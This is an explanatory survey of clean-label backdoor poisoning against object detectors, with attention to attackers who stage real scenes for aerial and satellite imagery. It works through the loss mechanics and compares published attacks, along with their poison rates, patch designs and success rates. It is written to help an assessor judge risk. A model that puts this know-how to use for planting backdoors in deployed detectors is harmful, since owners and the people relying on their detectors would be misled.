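# Clean-label poisoning of object detectors, including detectors for aerial and satellite images

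## How a detector learns from boxes, and what a scene-staging attacker controls

An object detector is a computer model that finds things in images. Given a photograph of a street or a satellite image of a harbour, it returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "car" or "ship" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To create the training data, annotators draw a box around each object in thousands of images and give it a class name. These boxes and class names are called annotations. A training program then adjusts the model until its boxes agree with the annotations.

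Poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by influencing its training data. It is clean-label when the attacker changes no annotations and each annotation fits the image the annotator saw, so a reviewer who compares the boxes with the images will find no mistakes. Many published clean-label attacks still require the attacker to edit image files. A scene-staging attacker controls what is on the ground when someone else takes the picture, but cannot change the image file, the annotations or the training process. This threat is particularly relevant to detectors for aerial and satellite images, because their owners photograph ground that other people occupy.

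How much a scene-staging attacker can achieve depends largely on how the training program treats the parts of an image outside any labeled box.

### Regions, boxes and background

A detector scores a large set of candidate regions and reports the best ones. In many designs, the candidates start from anchors, which are reference boxes of preset sizes placed at regular positions across the image. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) used nine anchors at each position, or roughly 20,000 for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. Dropping those that cross the image border leaves about 6,000.

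The annotator may have drawn only two boxes on that image, but the training program must label every anchor as object or background. It does so using intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10-pixel squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 1/3. Ren and colleagues count an anchor as an object if its IoU with some annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. They count any other anchor as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. The remaining anchors are not used in training.

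Other detectors use different thresholds. For example, RetinaNet, introduced by Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, labels a reference box as an object if its overlap is at least 0.5 and as background if it is below 0.4. Newer "anchor-free" models start from points instead of reference boxes, but they also need a matching rule. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection* that this rule is the essential difference between the two designs, because the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared when they gave both the same definition of object and background examples.

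Under all of these rules, annotators mark only where objects are. The program treats any region that no box covers, such as a patch of tarmac, as background, and the detector learns from each of these regions to report nothing. Background makes up nearly the whole image. Lin and colleagues put the number of candidate locations at 10,000 to 100,000 per image, only a few of which contain objects.

### The objectness loss, worked for one image

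A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's current output is, and training consists of small adjustments that reduce it. The part that matters here concerns objectness, the model's confidence that a candidate contains any object at all. The simplest version comes from the original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detector. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and let each cell predict two boxes, 98 in all. For each annotated object, one of these predictions is "responsible": it belongs to the cell where the object's centre falls, and it overlaps the annotated box better than its neighbour does. The objectness part of the loss is then

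$$L_{\text{obj}} = \sum_{i \in R} (c_i - u_i)^2 \; + \; 0.5 \sum_{i \notin R} c_i^2$$

where *c* is the confidence that the model currently gives to prediction *i*, *R* is the set of responsible predictions, and *u* is the IoU between a responsible prediction and its annotated box. For a responsible prediction the target is *u*. For all the others the target is zero.

Take an image with two boxes, one around a car and one around a truck. It also shows an old trailer, which nobody boxed because trailers are not on the list of classes. The annotation is therefore correct. Two predictions are responsible and 96 are not. With invented but plausible confidence scores, the sum looks like this:

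| Predictions | Number | Current confidence | Target | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Unboxed trailer | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Remaining background | 95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.119 |
| Total | 98 | | | 0.399 |

The trailer supplies 45% of the objectness loss. How strongly each loss term affects a training step depends on its slope, and the slopes for the trailer and the truck have the same size, 0.6, with opposite signs. The step therefore lowers the model's confidence in the trailer as strongly as it raises its confidence in the truck. A background region affects training strongly only where the model wrongly expects an object.

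The losses from the 95 easy regions also add up. Redmon and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 because the many empty cells, all pushing towards zero, often overpowered the few cells with objects. Lin and colleagues went further with focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. (The exponent is adjustable; 2 worked best for them.) In the example above, the trailer would keep 36% of its loss and an easy background region only 0.25%. They wanted training to concentrate on hard background examples, which is sensible for ordinary purposes, but it also means that an unboxed thing that looks like an object affects training far more than its size would suggest.

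### Three families of detector

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes, classes and scores in a single pass through the network. Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. Its first network proposes regions that may contain an object, and its second classifies each proposal and refines its box. DETR belongs to a third family, built on the transformer, the attention-based type of network used in language models. It makes a fixed number of predictions for the entire image at once.

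Detector families differ in how much weight they give the background. Faster R-CNN's first stage computes its loss on a random sample of 256 anchors per image. At most half of them are objects, and background fills the rest of the sample where objects are few. If ten anchors match the car and the truck, the sample includes 246 of the roughly 6,000 background anchors, so each has about a 4% chance of contributing to the loss on a given pass. In the second stage, the target is three background regions for each object region, according to *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016). The usual setting in Fast R-CNN, the earlier model that supplies this stage, also requires each background region to overlap an annotated box by at least 0.1. In implementations that keep this minimum, ground far from every object trains only the first stage.

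DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), pairs each annotated object with exactly one prediction instead of matching objects to anchors. It chooses the set of pairs that fits best overall and trains every unpaired prediction to output a "no object" class. Unpaired predictions outnumber objects, so the loss gives the "no object" term a tenth of the normal weight.

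Recent YOLO models have dropped the separate objectness score. *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) describes YOLOv8 as having one branch for the class, one for the box, and no separate branch for objectness. Some descriptions of YOLOv8 differ, but this matters little here because the class scores can carry the same signal. The classification loss in *TOOD* (2021), a paper on the kind of task-aligned matching that YOLOv8 also uses, includes background anchors as well as matched ones. The detector therefore learns to give a candidate on bare ground a low score for every class, which marks it as background.

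Detectors usually produce several overlapping candidate boxes for one object, and most remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it reaches a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. DETR and some newer YOLO models do not use NMS. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, report that YOLO26 needs no NMS and that the larger YOLO27 models have moved to transformer decoding, although they call the YOLO27 results preliminary.

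NMS keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping candidates, so an attacker who wants to hide a truck needs every candidate covering it to score below the reporting threshold, but one who wants to create a false truck needs only one candidate to score above it.

### Measuring accuracy and measuring attacks

The standard accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with an annotated box meets a set threshold. For each class, average precision summarises what fraction of reported boxes are correct and what fraction of real objects the detector finds as the confidence threshold is lowered. mAP is the mean of these scores over all classes. On COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, researchers usually average again over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

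An owner who watches only mAP will miss many changes in the detector's behaviour. In a detector with 20 classes, a fall in one class's AP from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers mAP by 0.005. Behaviour that appears only with a particular cue does not affect mAP if the test images never contain that cue.

Researchers measure that behaviour with the attack success rate (ASR). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for detectors as the fraction of triggered inputs in which the desired misbehaviour occurs. Papers differ in what they count as an input. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) divides the number of objects that vanished, or of false boxes that appeared, by the number of triggers placed. Suppose a tester puts triggers on 100 cars in 20 images and 80 cars vanish. The ASR per trigger is 80%, but if one car remains in each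 image, the share of images in which every car vanished is zero. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for the same model, so readers have to check the denominator before comparing them.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Evasion changes the input at the time of use. It includes camouflage and the adversarial examples that Abbasi and colleagues describe, which are small, often imperceptible changes to an image that make an untampered model fail. Poisoning changes what the model learns during training. The two are easy to confuse in a detector, because a large enough sticker on a car may hide it from any model. If a detector that never saw the poisoned data also misses the car with the sticker, the poison did not cause the miss. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model.

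Poisoning can make a detector worse, either on all images or on one class, and a careful test on clean images can reveal this damage. It can also plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen visual cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger may make the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or assign an object the wrong class. A backdoor is the harder problem for an owner because the detector still passes ordinary tests. A backdoor also takes more work for the attacker, who must get the trigger into the training images and then put it in front of the camera after the owner has deployed the model.

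### Why clean labels are hard in classification

Researchers developed clean-label poisoning on image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture. In older dirty-label poisoning, the attacker stamps a trigger on pictures of cats and dogs, for example, and relabels them as "ship". Nothing else in the pictures accounts for the label, so the model readily learns to associate the trigger with "ship". But a person who looks through the data can see that the labels are wrong.

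A clean-label attacker can put the trigger only on real ships, and a real ship has a hull and water around it. These features already account for the label, so the model tends to learn them and ignore the trigger. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found this basic attack ineffective on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, unless around 70% of the target class was poisoned.

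The better attacks get around the competition between the trigger and the object's true features by altering the pixels. The label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) makes the true features harder to learn, either by adding small adversarial perturbations or by using a generative model to blend in features of other classes. The trigger is then easier to learn than the ship's own features. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) uses no trigger. It alters correctly labelled training images so that the network's internal representation of them is close to that of one chosen test image, which the trained model then misclassifies.

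Zeng and colleagues optimise the trigger so that the network responds to it as an exaggerated feature of the target class, and it no longer has to compete with the real features. On Tiny-ImageNet, they poisoned 0.05% of the training images, which is 10% of the target class because the dataset has 200 classes of equal size. The trigger then caused 85.81% of test images to be classified as the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label methods at the same poisoning rate. They also report that the attack worked when they applied triggers to physical objects at test time.

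The successful methods above do not transfer directly to an attacker who can only arrange a scene. They all use an optimisation program to calculate changes to training pixels, and someone who parks a truck or paints a surface cannot add such precise changes to a photograph that a satellite has not yet taken.

### The scene-staging attacker

The attacker controls the objects in a scene, their surfaces and surroundings, and their arrangement when the image is taken. The attacker does not control the camera's position, the light, the resolution, later cropping and compression, or which images enter the training set. The attacker also cannot see the annotations or the model and is not told whether the attack worked, though an outsider can often guess the class list from the model owner's business.

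The attacker in Cheng and colleagues' work edits a share of the image files in a dataset that others will download, leaves the annotations unchanged, and therefore knows that every edited image is in the training data. A scene-staging attacker acts before the image is annotated. The annotator may box what was staged, ignore it, or discard the image as odd, so the attacker does not control what the detector learns from the image. The result is clean-label as long as the annotator labels honestly and is not mistaken about what the image shows.

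Detection also has two features that help the attacker and that classification lacks. The more important is that a detector's training program labels every unboxed region as empty without anyone checking it again, whereas a classifier's training data has no implicit labels. A clean-label attacker who wants the model to associate a cue with "nothing here" can therefore put the cue on open ground, where the annotator will correctly leave it unboxed. The attacker does not need to change a label or overcome the true features of a labelled object. Cheng and colleagues built their attack on this property, which they regard as inherent to deep-learning detectors.

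A detector also learns from many examples in each image, whereas a classifier learns one label per image. COCO's training images contain 7 annotated objects on average and up to 63, and overhead views of car parks or harbours can also be crowded. Ten images with 63 objects each would be 0.008% of COCO's 118,000 training images but about 0.08% of its objects, a share nine times as large. A poisoning rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of images or of objects.

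The cue must compete with the truck's own features when the attacker uses it, much as clean-label triggers do in classification. During training the cue lay on bare ground, with no object beneath it to conflict with the "nothing here" signal. The attacker wants it to work on top of a truck, and the detector has learned what trucks look like from thousands of annotated examples. The loss lowers confidence wherever the cue appears without a box, but it has no term for what should happen when the cue and a truck occupy the same region. Whether the cue suppresses the detection there has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may well depend on the cue's size, the detector and the number of examples.

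## Deciding which published attacks fit the case

Researchers have planted backdoors in many detectors, and some report success rates above 95%. Most of their experiments give the attacker powers that someone on the ground doesn't have. An assessor can sort the experiments by who changes the pixels and when, who decides the boxes, and who controls the training. In a staged scene, the attacker arranges the scene before the camera takes the picture, the owner's annotators decide the boxes, and the owner controls the training. An attack that needs different conditions may still show what a detector can learn, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often a staged scene would succeed.

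### Finding the answers in a paper

Most papers on backdoors have a section called "threat model", which lists what the attacker can do. The assessor should start there and then check it against the method and the experiments. Words such as "physical" and "practical" need care because they often describe the attack at deployment, not how the training data was poisoned. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a mug as its trigger so that an attacker can put a real one in front of a deployed camera. To poison the training data, however, the researchers digitally inserted photographs of the mug, taken from several viewpoints, and changed the labels. A scene-staging attacker could show the mug to the camera but could not edit the training images or their labels.

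The assessor needs to know whether annotators drew the boxes before or after the pixels changed. Many experiments take a public dataset such as COCO, keep its boxes and add the trigger to the images. The annotators never saw the trigger, so these experiments don't test how annotators would react to a staged scene.

Researchers always train the models in their own experiments, so the question about training is what the attack would need from a real owner. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) hid people from detectors with natural triggers such as a T-shirt. According to *TransCAB* (2022), a later attack with similar triggers, *Dangerous Cloaking* assumed an attacker who trains the model and hands it over, although its triggers sound close to staging.

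Summaries in other papers are a poor substitute for this check. Cheng and colleagues pasted a patch of random noise onto background regions or onto objects of the target class. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, a study of detectors for laser scans, wrongly describe this attack as matching the internal features of poisoned images to those of a target class.

### BadDet and its four attacks

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point and defines most of the attack types that later papers use. Its attacker edits some of the images and annotations in a clean dataset and publishes the result for others to train on, but has no access to the training itself.

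In the main experiments, the target class was "person" and the trigger was a small chessboard pattern blended half and half with the image. Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a smaller benchmark with 20 classes. Each range in the table covers both detectors on both datasets.

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Change to the annotations | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success rate |
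|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A random spot in the image | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95.4–98.3% |
| Regional misclassification | The corner of each object that is not a person | Rename the object "person" and keep its box | 30% | 59.4–88.2% |
| Global misclassification | The top-left corner of the image | Rename every object in the image "person" | 30% | 47.4–75.7% |
| Disappearance | The corner of each person's box | Delete the boxes of all the people | 20% | 55.3–80.0% |

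Chan and colleagues counted a person as vanished if the detector's confidence fell from above 0.5 to below it. An owner who moderately lowered the reporting threshold would recover few of these people, because more than 80% of the vanished boxes had a confidence below 0.15. The chessboard hid few people simply by covering them, since fewer than 5% disappeared on detectors trained without the poison.

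The generation attack worked far better than the disappearance attack. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that the detector only has to recognise the chessboard to report a false person, but to miss a real one it has to let the chessboard outweigh everything it has learned about how people look. The amount of poison also mattered. With "sheep" as the target class, only 1% of the training images contained poison for the disappearance attack, and its success rate fell to 37.2%. The generation attack, which doesn't depend on how many sheep there are, stayed at 98.7%.

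An attacker who stages scenes could put a chessboard on the ground, but each of these attacks also needs a false annotation. An honest annotator will not draw a "person" box around a chessboard, rename a car, or leave every visible person in a picture unboxed. In the generation attack, the chessboard is linked to the class "person" only because the attacker wrote that link into the annotation file. The figures of 95% and more therefore don't measure what an attacker can achieve by staging scenes.

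### Hiding any object by shrinking its box

Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack works on one chosen class. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger meant to hide objects of any class. The attacker picks objects at random, puts a white patch covering 1% of the box in the middle of each one, and sets the box's width and height to zero, leaving the object's class and centre point in the annotation file.

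A box with no area overlaps nothing, so the training program treats the whole object as background. The same white patch appears on every such object, so the detector learns to treat the patch as a sign of background.

Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and reported mAP, rather than attack success rate, on test images in which every object carried the patch. The poisoned Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 36.9 on ordinary images to 10.6 on patched ones. An unpoisoned Faster R-CNN fell only from 37.4 to 35.2, so hiding 1% of each object under the patch explains little of the drop. Poisoned Sparse R-CNN and TOOD detectors fell from 39.0 to 7.7 and from 41.1 to 13.5. However, when *BadDet+* (2026) re-tested this attack, the attack's success varied widely between detectors.

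They also argue that the attack would get past human inspection because annotators often miss objects in crowded images, which is plausible for a single image but much less so for a dataset. Their formulas count each object as one sample, and COCO's training images contain about 860,000 annotated objects. Poisoning 5% of them would leave roughly 43,000 objects with a white square in the middle and a box with no area. A search of the annotation file for such boxes would find all of them.

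Luo and colleagues printed the trigger patch, stuck it on objects such as a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The poisoned detector missed the objects in the example frames they show, but they give no success rate. They used the printed patch only to test the trained detector, while the training images still had digital patches and altered bounding boxes.

### Changing the labels and leaving the images alone

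In *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has the opposite powers from a scene-stager's. The attacker works for a company that labels images for the owner, and can write false labels but can't change the images or the training.

An attacker who can't add a patch needs a trigger that is already in the images. Chen and colleagues used a combination of ordinary objects. They chose COCO images that contain a person, a car and a traffic light, about 1.5% of the training set, and removed "traffic light" from each image's list of labels. The model learned to miss the traffic light when all three were present.

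The combination of classes has to be short. Images that contain only some of the classes keep their correct labels, and a longer combination has more of these partial matches, which train the model to label objects correctly.

On COCO, the attack succeeded in 89.1% of test cases with one type of model and 96.1% with another, and the highest figure at any point in training was 98.2%. These percentages exclude images that a clean model already got wrong. For the second model type, those made up 36.6% of the images with the trigger, so the 96.1% applies to the remaining 63.4%.

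All of these models were multi-label classifiers, which list the classes in a picture without locating them. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work on object detection too, but they left testing this to future work. *CIS-BA* (2025) has since applied the idea to detectors, in a setting where the owner outsources only the annotation, so the attacker can change only labels.

An attacker who stages scenes could easily bring a person, a car and a traffic light together in front of a deployed camera, but can't make the annotators leave the traffic light out of the training annotations. An owner who buys annotations from a contractor should still worry about this attack. The remedy is to check the contractor's work, and nothing that happens on the ground changes the exposure.

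### Two meanings of "clean-label"

The term "clean-label" doesn't settle any of the three questions, because researchers use it to mean either that the attacker left the annotation files alone or that the annotations fit the image. Abbasi and colleagues use both meanings in one survey. In their notation a clean-label example keeps its original label, while in their list of attack types it keeps a plausible one. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper on classifiers, also switches between attackers who cannot change labels and labels that are correct. Cheng and colleagues require both that the files stay unchanged and that they list as many objects as the image shows.

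The difference between unchanged labels and correct labels rarely matters in classification. If an attacker slightly alters the pixels in a picture of a ship and leaves the label alone, "ship" is still right. A detector's training image contains many objects, so its annotations can easily be unchanged but no longer correct.

Suppose an aerial image shows three trucks in a yard, and the annotators have boxed all three. An attacker pastes a fourth truck, with an orange square on its roof, onto an empty part of the yard and doesn't touch the annotation file. The attack is clean-label in the sense that nobody edited the labels, but the image now has four trucks and only three boxes. Training treats the fourth truck as background, so the detector learns the same thing as if Luo and colleagues' attacker had shrunk that truck's box to nothing. A reviewer who counted the trucks would notice the missing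 box.

The boxes can also be correct even though the attacker has changed the annotation file. If the attacker paints out one of three trucks and deletes its box, the two remaining boxes still fit the two remaining trucks.

The fourth truck could instead be real, parked there before the picture was taken. No annotation file exists yet, so the attacker trivially meets the condition of leaving it unedited. A careful annotator sees a truck with an orange square on the roof and draws a box around it. The detector then learns that a truck with an orange square is a truck, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. An attack that succeeds with a pasted truck can therefore fail completely with a parked one, even though a paper could call both clean-label.

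The fit also depends on which version of the image the annotator saw. In *TransCAB* the boxes are correct for the full-size picture, but the smaller copy the training software makes from it shows something else. This kind of poisoning requires exact control over the pixels in the file, so an attacker who can only stage the scene can't use it.

### Where the published attacks fall

The table applies the three questions to the attacks above. The last row is the case to be judged.

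| Attack | Who changes the training pixels, and when | Who decides the boxes | Who controls training | Open to a scene-staging attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Attacker, in the files | Attacker adds, deletes or renames them | Owner | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Attacker, in the files | Attacker shrinks them to zero | Owner | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Attacker, in the files | Attacker changes the labels | Possibly an outside supplier | No |
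| *Dangerous Cloaking* | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Nobody | Attacker, as annotator (class lists only) | Owner | No |
| *CIS-BA* | Nobody | Attacker, as annotator | Owner | No |
| *TransCAB* | Attacker, in the files | Attacker, correctly for the full-size image | Owner | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Attacker, in the files after annotation | Original annotators, who never saw the trigger | Owner | Not as tested, but only the pixels differ |
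| Parsons and Li | Simulated: researchers add points to recorded laser scans | Original annotators, who never saw the trigger | Owner | Perhaps, but untested outside simulation |
| Scene-staging attacker | Attacker, on the ground before the picture | Owner's annotators, who see the staged scene | Owner | Yes |

No published attack matches the last row in every column. The attacks by Cheng and colleagues and by Parsons and Li come closest, because the attacker can't falsify the boxes or control the owner's training. Most of the reported success, including the 95–98% for false objects, the collapse in mAP under Luo and colleagues' attack and the 98.2% for false labels, comes from attacks that someone who can only stage scenes couldn't carry out.

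Those figures aren't upper limits on what a weaker attacker can achieve. A stronger attacker could always do whatever a weaker one does, but each paper tests one attack, not the best possible one. The 55.3% that Chan and colleagues measured for disappearance in one of their tests therefore doesn't show that staging must do worse.

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of the exact case, in which someone places real objects in a scene, a camera photographs it, annotators who see the objects draw the boxes, and an owner trains an image detector in the ordinary way. The closest work, published by Parsons and Li in June 2026, is on detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points. The attacker attaches an object to some of the cars that a data-collection vehicle will pass. Annotators box those cars correctly,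 and the detector learns to associate the object with cars. When a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the object, the detector should report a car.

The experiment was digital. Parsons and Li used a second detector, trained on public data, to find a cluster of points that it strongly identifies as a car. They added this cluster, the trigger, to cars in 16 of 3,260 recorded training scans and kept the existing boxes. After training on these scans, the PointPillars detector reported a car for 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists with the trigger and missed another 26% altogether. Parsons and Li counted any car reported within 3 metres of the trigger with a confidence of at least 0.1, which is a lenient standard. They call it an open question whether the attack is practical with a physical object.

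It is also unclear how much of this effect comes from the poison. Parsons and Li compared their trigger with a random ball of points of the same size, also added to the training data. With the random ball, the detector reported a car in 42% of cases and missed the person in the other 58%, so it failed every time. The trigger's design changed what the detector reported instead of the person, but not whether it lost the person. Both clusters began as a ball two metres across, big enough to cover a pedestrian. Parsons and Li don't compare the results for either cluster with those from a detector trained without poison, so their figures can't separate the effect of poisoning from simple obstruction.

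They also point to earlier clean-label backdoors with physical triggers in classifying traffic lights and finding lanes from camera images, neither of which is object detection. For detectors that work on ordinary images, the closest experiments are still those of Cheng and colleagues.

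## Poisoning the images while the annotations stay unchanged

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the attacker pastes a small patch into some images of a finished dataset and leaves the annotation files unchanged. In the disappearance attack, the attacker puts the patches on background regions, and the detector learns to miss objects that carry the patch. In the generation attack, the attacker puts them on objects of one chosen class, and the detector learns to report that class wherever the patch appears.

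In most of the experiments, the patch was a square of random noise, 30 pixels wide, that completely replaced whatever was beneath it.

### Teaching the detector that a patch means "nothing here"

For the disappearance attack, a program scattered five copies of the patch over each chosen image. It picked positions at random and rejected any that touched an annotated box or another copy, so every patch lay in a region that the training program treats as background.

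In the YOLO loss from the earlier worked example, a candidate over such a patch has a target confidence of zero and contributes 0.5*c*² to the loss. If the half-trained model gives it a confidence of 0.4, it adds 0.08, and the next training step lowers that confidence by adjusting all the weights that raised it, whether they respond to the patch or to the grass around it. Because the patch stays the same over thousands of images while the grass varies, the model learns to associate the patch with background.

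YOLO computes the class loss only for grid cells that contain an object, so training doesn't link the patch to any class. The attacker can later use the patch to hide an object of any class, whereas the disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues hides only one class. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage learns the same association. It doesn't pass low-scoring regions to the second stage, so the detector reports no box there.

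This explains the direction of the learning but not its strength. Suppose a simplified detector adds up evidence for an object and converts the total into a confidence with the logistic function. Bare ground starts at −3, a confidence of about 5%. A truck adds 6, for a total of 3 and a confidence of 95%. If the owner reports everything above 25%, which corresponds to a total of −1.1, the patch must subtract more than 4.1 to hide the truck. On bare ground, a patch that strong would lower the confidence from 5% to 0.08%. A detector that did not respond to the patch would do nearly as well on the training data, because the loss on a 5% candidate is already only about 0.001.

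Real networks don't simply add up evidence, and they are trained on the patch long before they have learned to score bare ground at 5%. Early in training, a network may well score a sharp-edged square as an object, and the loss then pushes that score down hard. Measurements by Cheng and colleagues fit this account. They tested YOLOv3 after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and found that the disappearance attack already succeeded very often after the first. With 10% of the images poisoned, though, one epoch contains about 59,000 patches, so it isn't a short exposure.

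They suspect that the network learns the disappearance attack quickly because background is mostly simple textures, such as brick walls, plain sky and calm water. A noise patch is also a simple texture, so the network easily groups it with the background. The network took somewhat longer to learn the generation attack, which they attribute to the more abstract features that define an object class.

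They also mapped the confidence scores inside the trained detectors. With the patch on an object, the poisoned YOLOv3 gave much lower objectness scores, and the first stage of the poisoned Faster R-CNN gave much lower foreground scores. These maps show individual examples, but the effect appears where the loss would lead us to expect it, in the decision between object and background.

### Results for four detectors

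Cheng and colleagues trained YOLOv3, YOLOv8, DETR and Faster R-CNN on COCO's 118,000 training images and tested them on its 5,000 validation images. They also trained a clean version of each detector and measured how often the patch alone fooled it. The table shows this control rate below each ASR.

| | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images poisoned for disappearance | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
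| Disappearance ASR | 93.5% | 85.9% | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| Same test, clean detector | 6.6% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Images poisoned for generation | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Generation ASR | 99.1% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 91.9% |
| Same test, clean detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| mAP of the clean detector | 44.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| mAP after disappearance poisoning | 43.6 | 53.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
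| mAP after generation poisoning | 43.4 | 53.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |

A clean YOLOv3, used as a control, missed 6.6% of the patched objects, while the poisoned one missed 93.5%, so the poison accounts for most of the misses. On ordinary images, poisoning lowered mAP by at most 0.9 points, too little for an owner to notice without a clean version of the same detector for comparison.

The 93.5% result in the disappearance test describes large, easily detected objects with the patch in a place that suits the attack. Cheng and colleagues put a patch only on objects that the same poisoned detector had found and classified correctly without it, so each miss is a change in behaviour. They also required the object's box to be at least five times as wide and five times as high as the patch. The patch then covers no more than 4% of the box and can't hide much by itself, but with a 30-pixel patch the rule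 leaves only objects at least 150 pixels on each side. An object 150 pixels square fills about 7% of a 640-by-480 image. The patch always sat at the object's centre, and in YOLO the grid cell at the centre is responsible for reporting the object.

The abstract reports a success rate above 92% with only 5% of images poisoned, but that result is for the disappearance attack on YOLOv3. For DETR and Faster R-CNN, the researchers poisoned every training image, so anyone who opened a single file would see five squares of noise. Even with every image poisoned, DETR missed only about half of the patched objects. The researchers give no results for these two detectors at lower poisoning rates, so the 77.0% for Faster R-CNN can't be taken as the risk from a small amount of poison.

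It is uncertain why the detectors differ. Faster R-CNN's sampling of anchors and the low weight that DETR gives to "no object" would both weaken the association learned from the poisoned images, though no experiment has isolated either. Dunnett and colleagues suggest in *BadDet+* that all disappearance attacks face the same difficulty, because detectors make so many background predictions that the poisoned ones supply only a small part of the training signal. The attack doesn't need a separate objectness score, since YOLOv8 learned the same association through its class scores.

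### How much poison disappearance needed

Cheng and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images for YOLOv3, keeping five patches in each. The image and patch counts below are calculated from COCO's size.

| Share of images poisoned | Images | Patches | Disappearance ASR | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 118,000 | 590,000 | 99.5% | 43.5 |
| 50% | 59,000 | 295,000 | 93.1% | 43.5 |
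| 20% | 23,600 | 118,000 | 91.9% | 42.0 |
| 10% | 11,800 | 59,000 | 93.5% | 43.6 |
| 5% | 5,900 | 29,500 | 92.6% | 43.9 |
| 1% | 1,180 | 5,900 | 43.9% | 42.5 |

The success rate hardly changes between 5% and 50%, and the small differences look like ordinary variation between training runs. It falls by more than half from 5% to 1%. There are no measurements in between, so the drop could be gradual or sudden.

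Even with 1% of the training images poisoned, the detector missed 43.9% of the patched objects, compared with 6.6% for the clean detector, so 1% is not a safe level. The experiment didn't test lower rates. It also used only one dataset size, so it's unclear whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned images or their number. For an owner with 2,000 training images, 1% is 20 images, and the results don't show whether 20 would be enough for the attack to work.

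The researchers also tried smaller patches, fainter patches, fewer patches per image and two other designs, a copyright mark and a melon. Disappearance ASR stayed between 96.8% and 99.5% in all of these runs, but they were all done with 100% of the training images poisoned. A 10-pixel patch that succeeds 97.9% of the time under that condition may do much worse when it appears in one training image in fifty. The runs also used the same patch size in training and testing, and *BadDet+* found the attack much weaker when the patch's size varied with the object's.

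Two of the runs contain the same total number of patches. One patch in each of the 118,000 images gave a success rate of 99.3%, while five patches in each of 23,600 images gave 91.9%. If that difference is more than chance, the number of poisoned images matters more than the total number of patches, and counting patches alone would understate the exposure of a dataset in which a cue appears only a few times per image but in almost every image.

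### Making a patch stand for a class

For the generation attack, Cheng and colleagues chose "hair dryer" as the target class and put the patch in the middle of every annotated hair dryer in the training set. The boxes and class names stayed correct.

Here both the objectness loss and the class loss help the attacker. If a half-trained detector gives the responsible prediction a confidence of 0.3, and that prediction has an IoU of 0.8 with the annotated box, the objectness loss is (0.3 − 0.8)², or 0.25, and training raises the confidence. The class loss also applies because the cell contains an object. If the model gives "hair dryer" a probability of 0.2, the class loss adds (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and training raises the probability. Training therefore strengthens the response to whatever is visible in the region, including the handle, the nozzle and the patch.

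The dataset has few hair dryers, and they vary in shape, colour and angle, whereas the patch is always the same. It also appears nowhere else, so the detector gets no background examples that would train it to ignore the patch. The patch is therefore probably the easiest way to recognise a hair dryer, and the network learns to do so from the patch alone.

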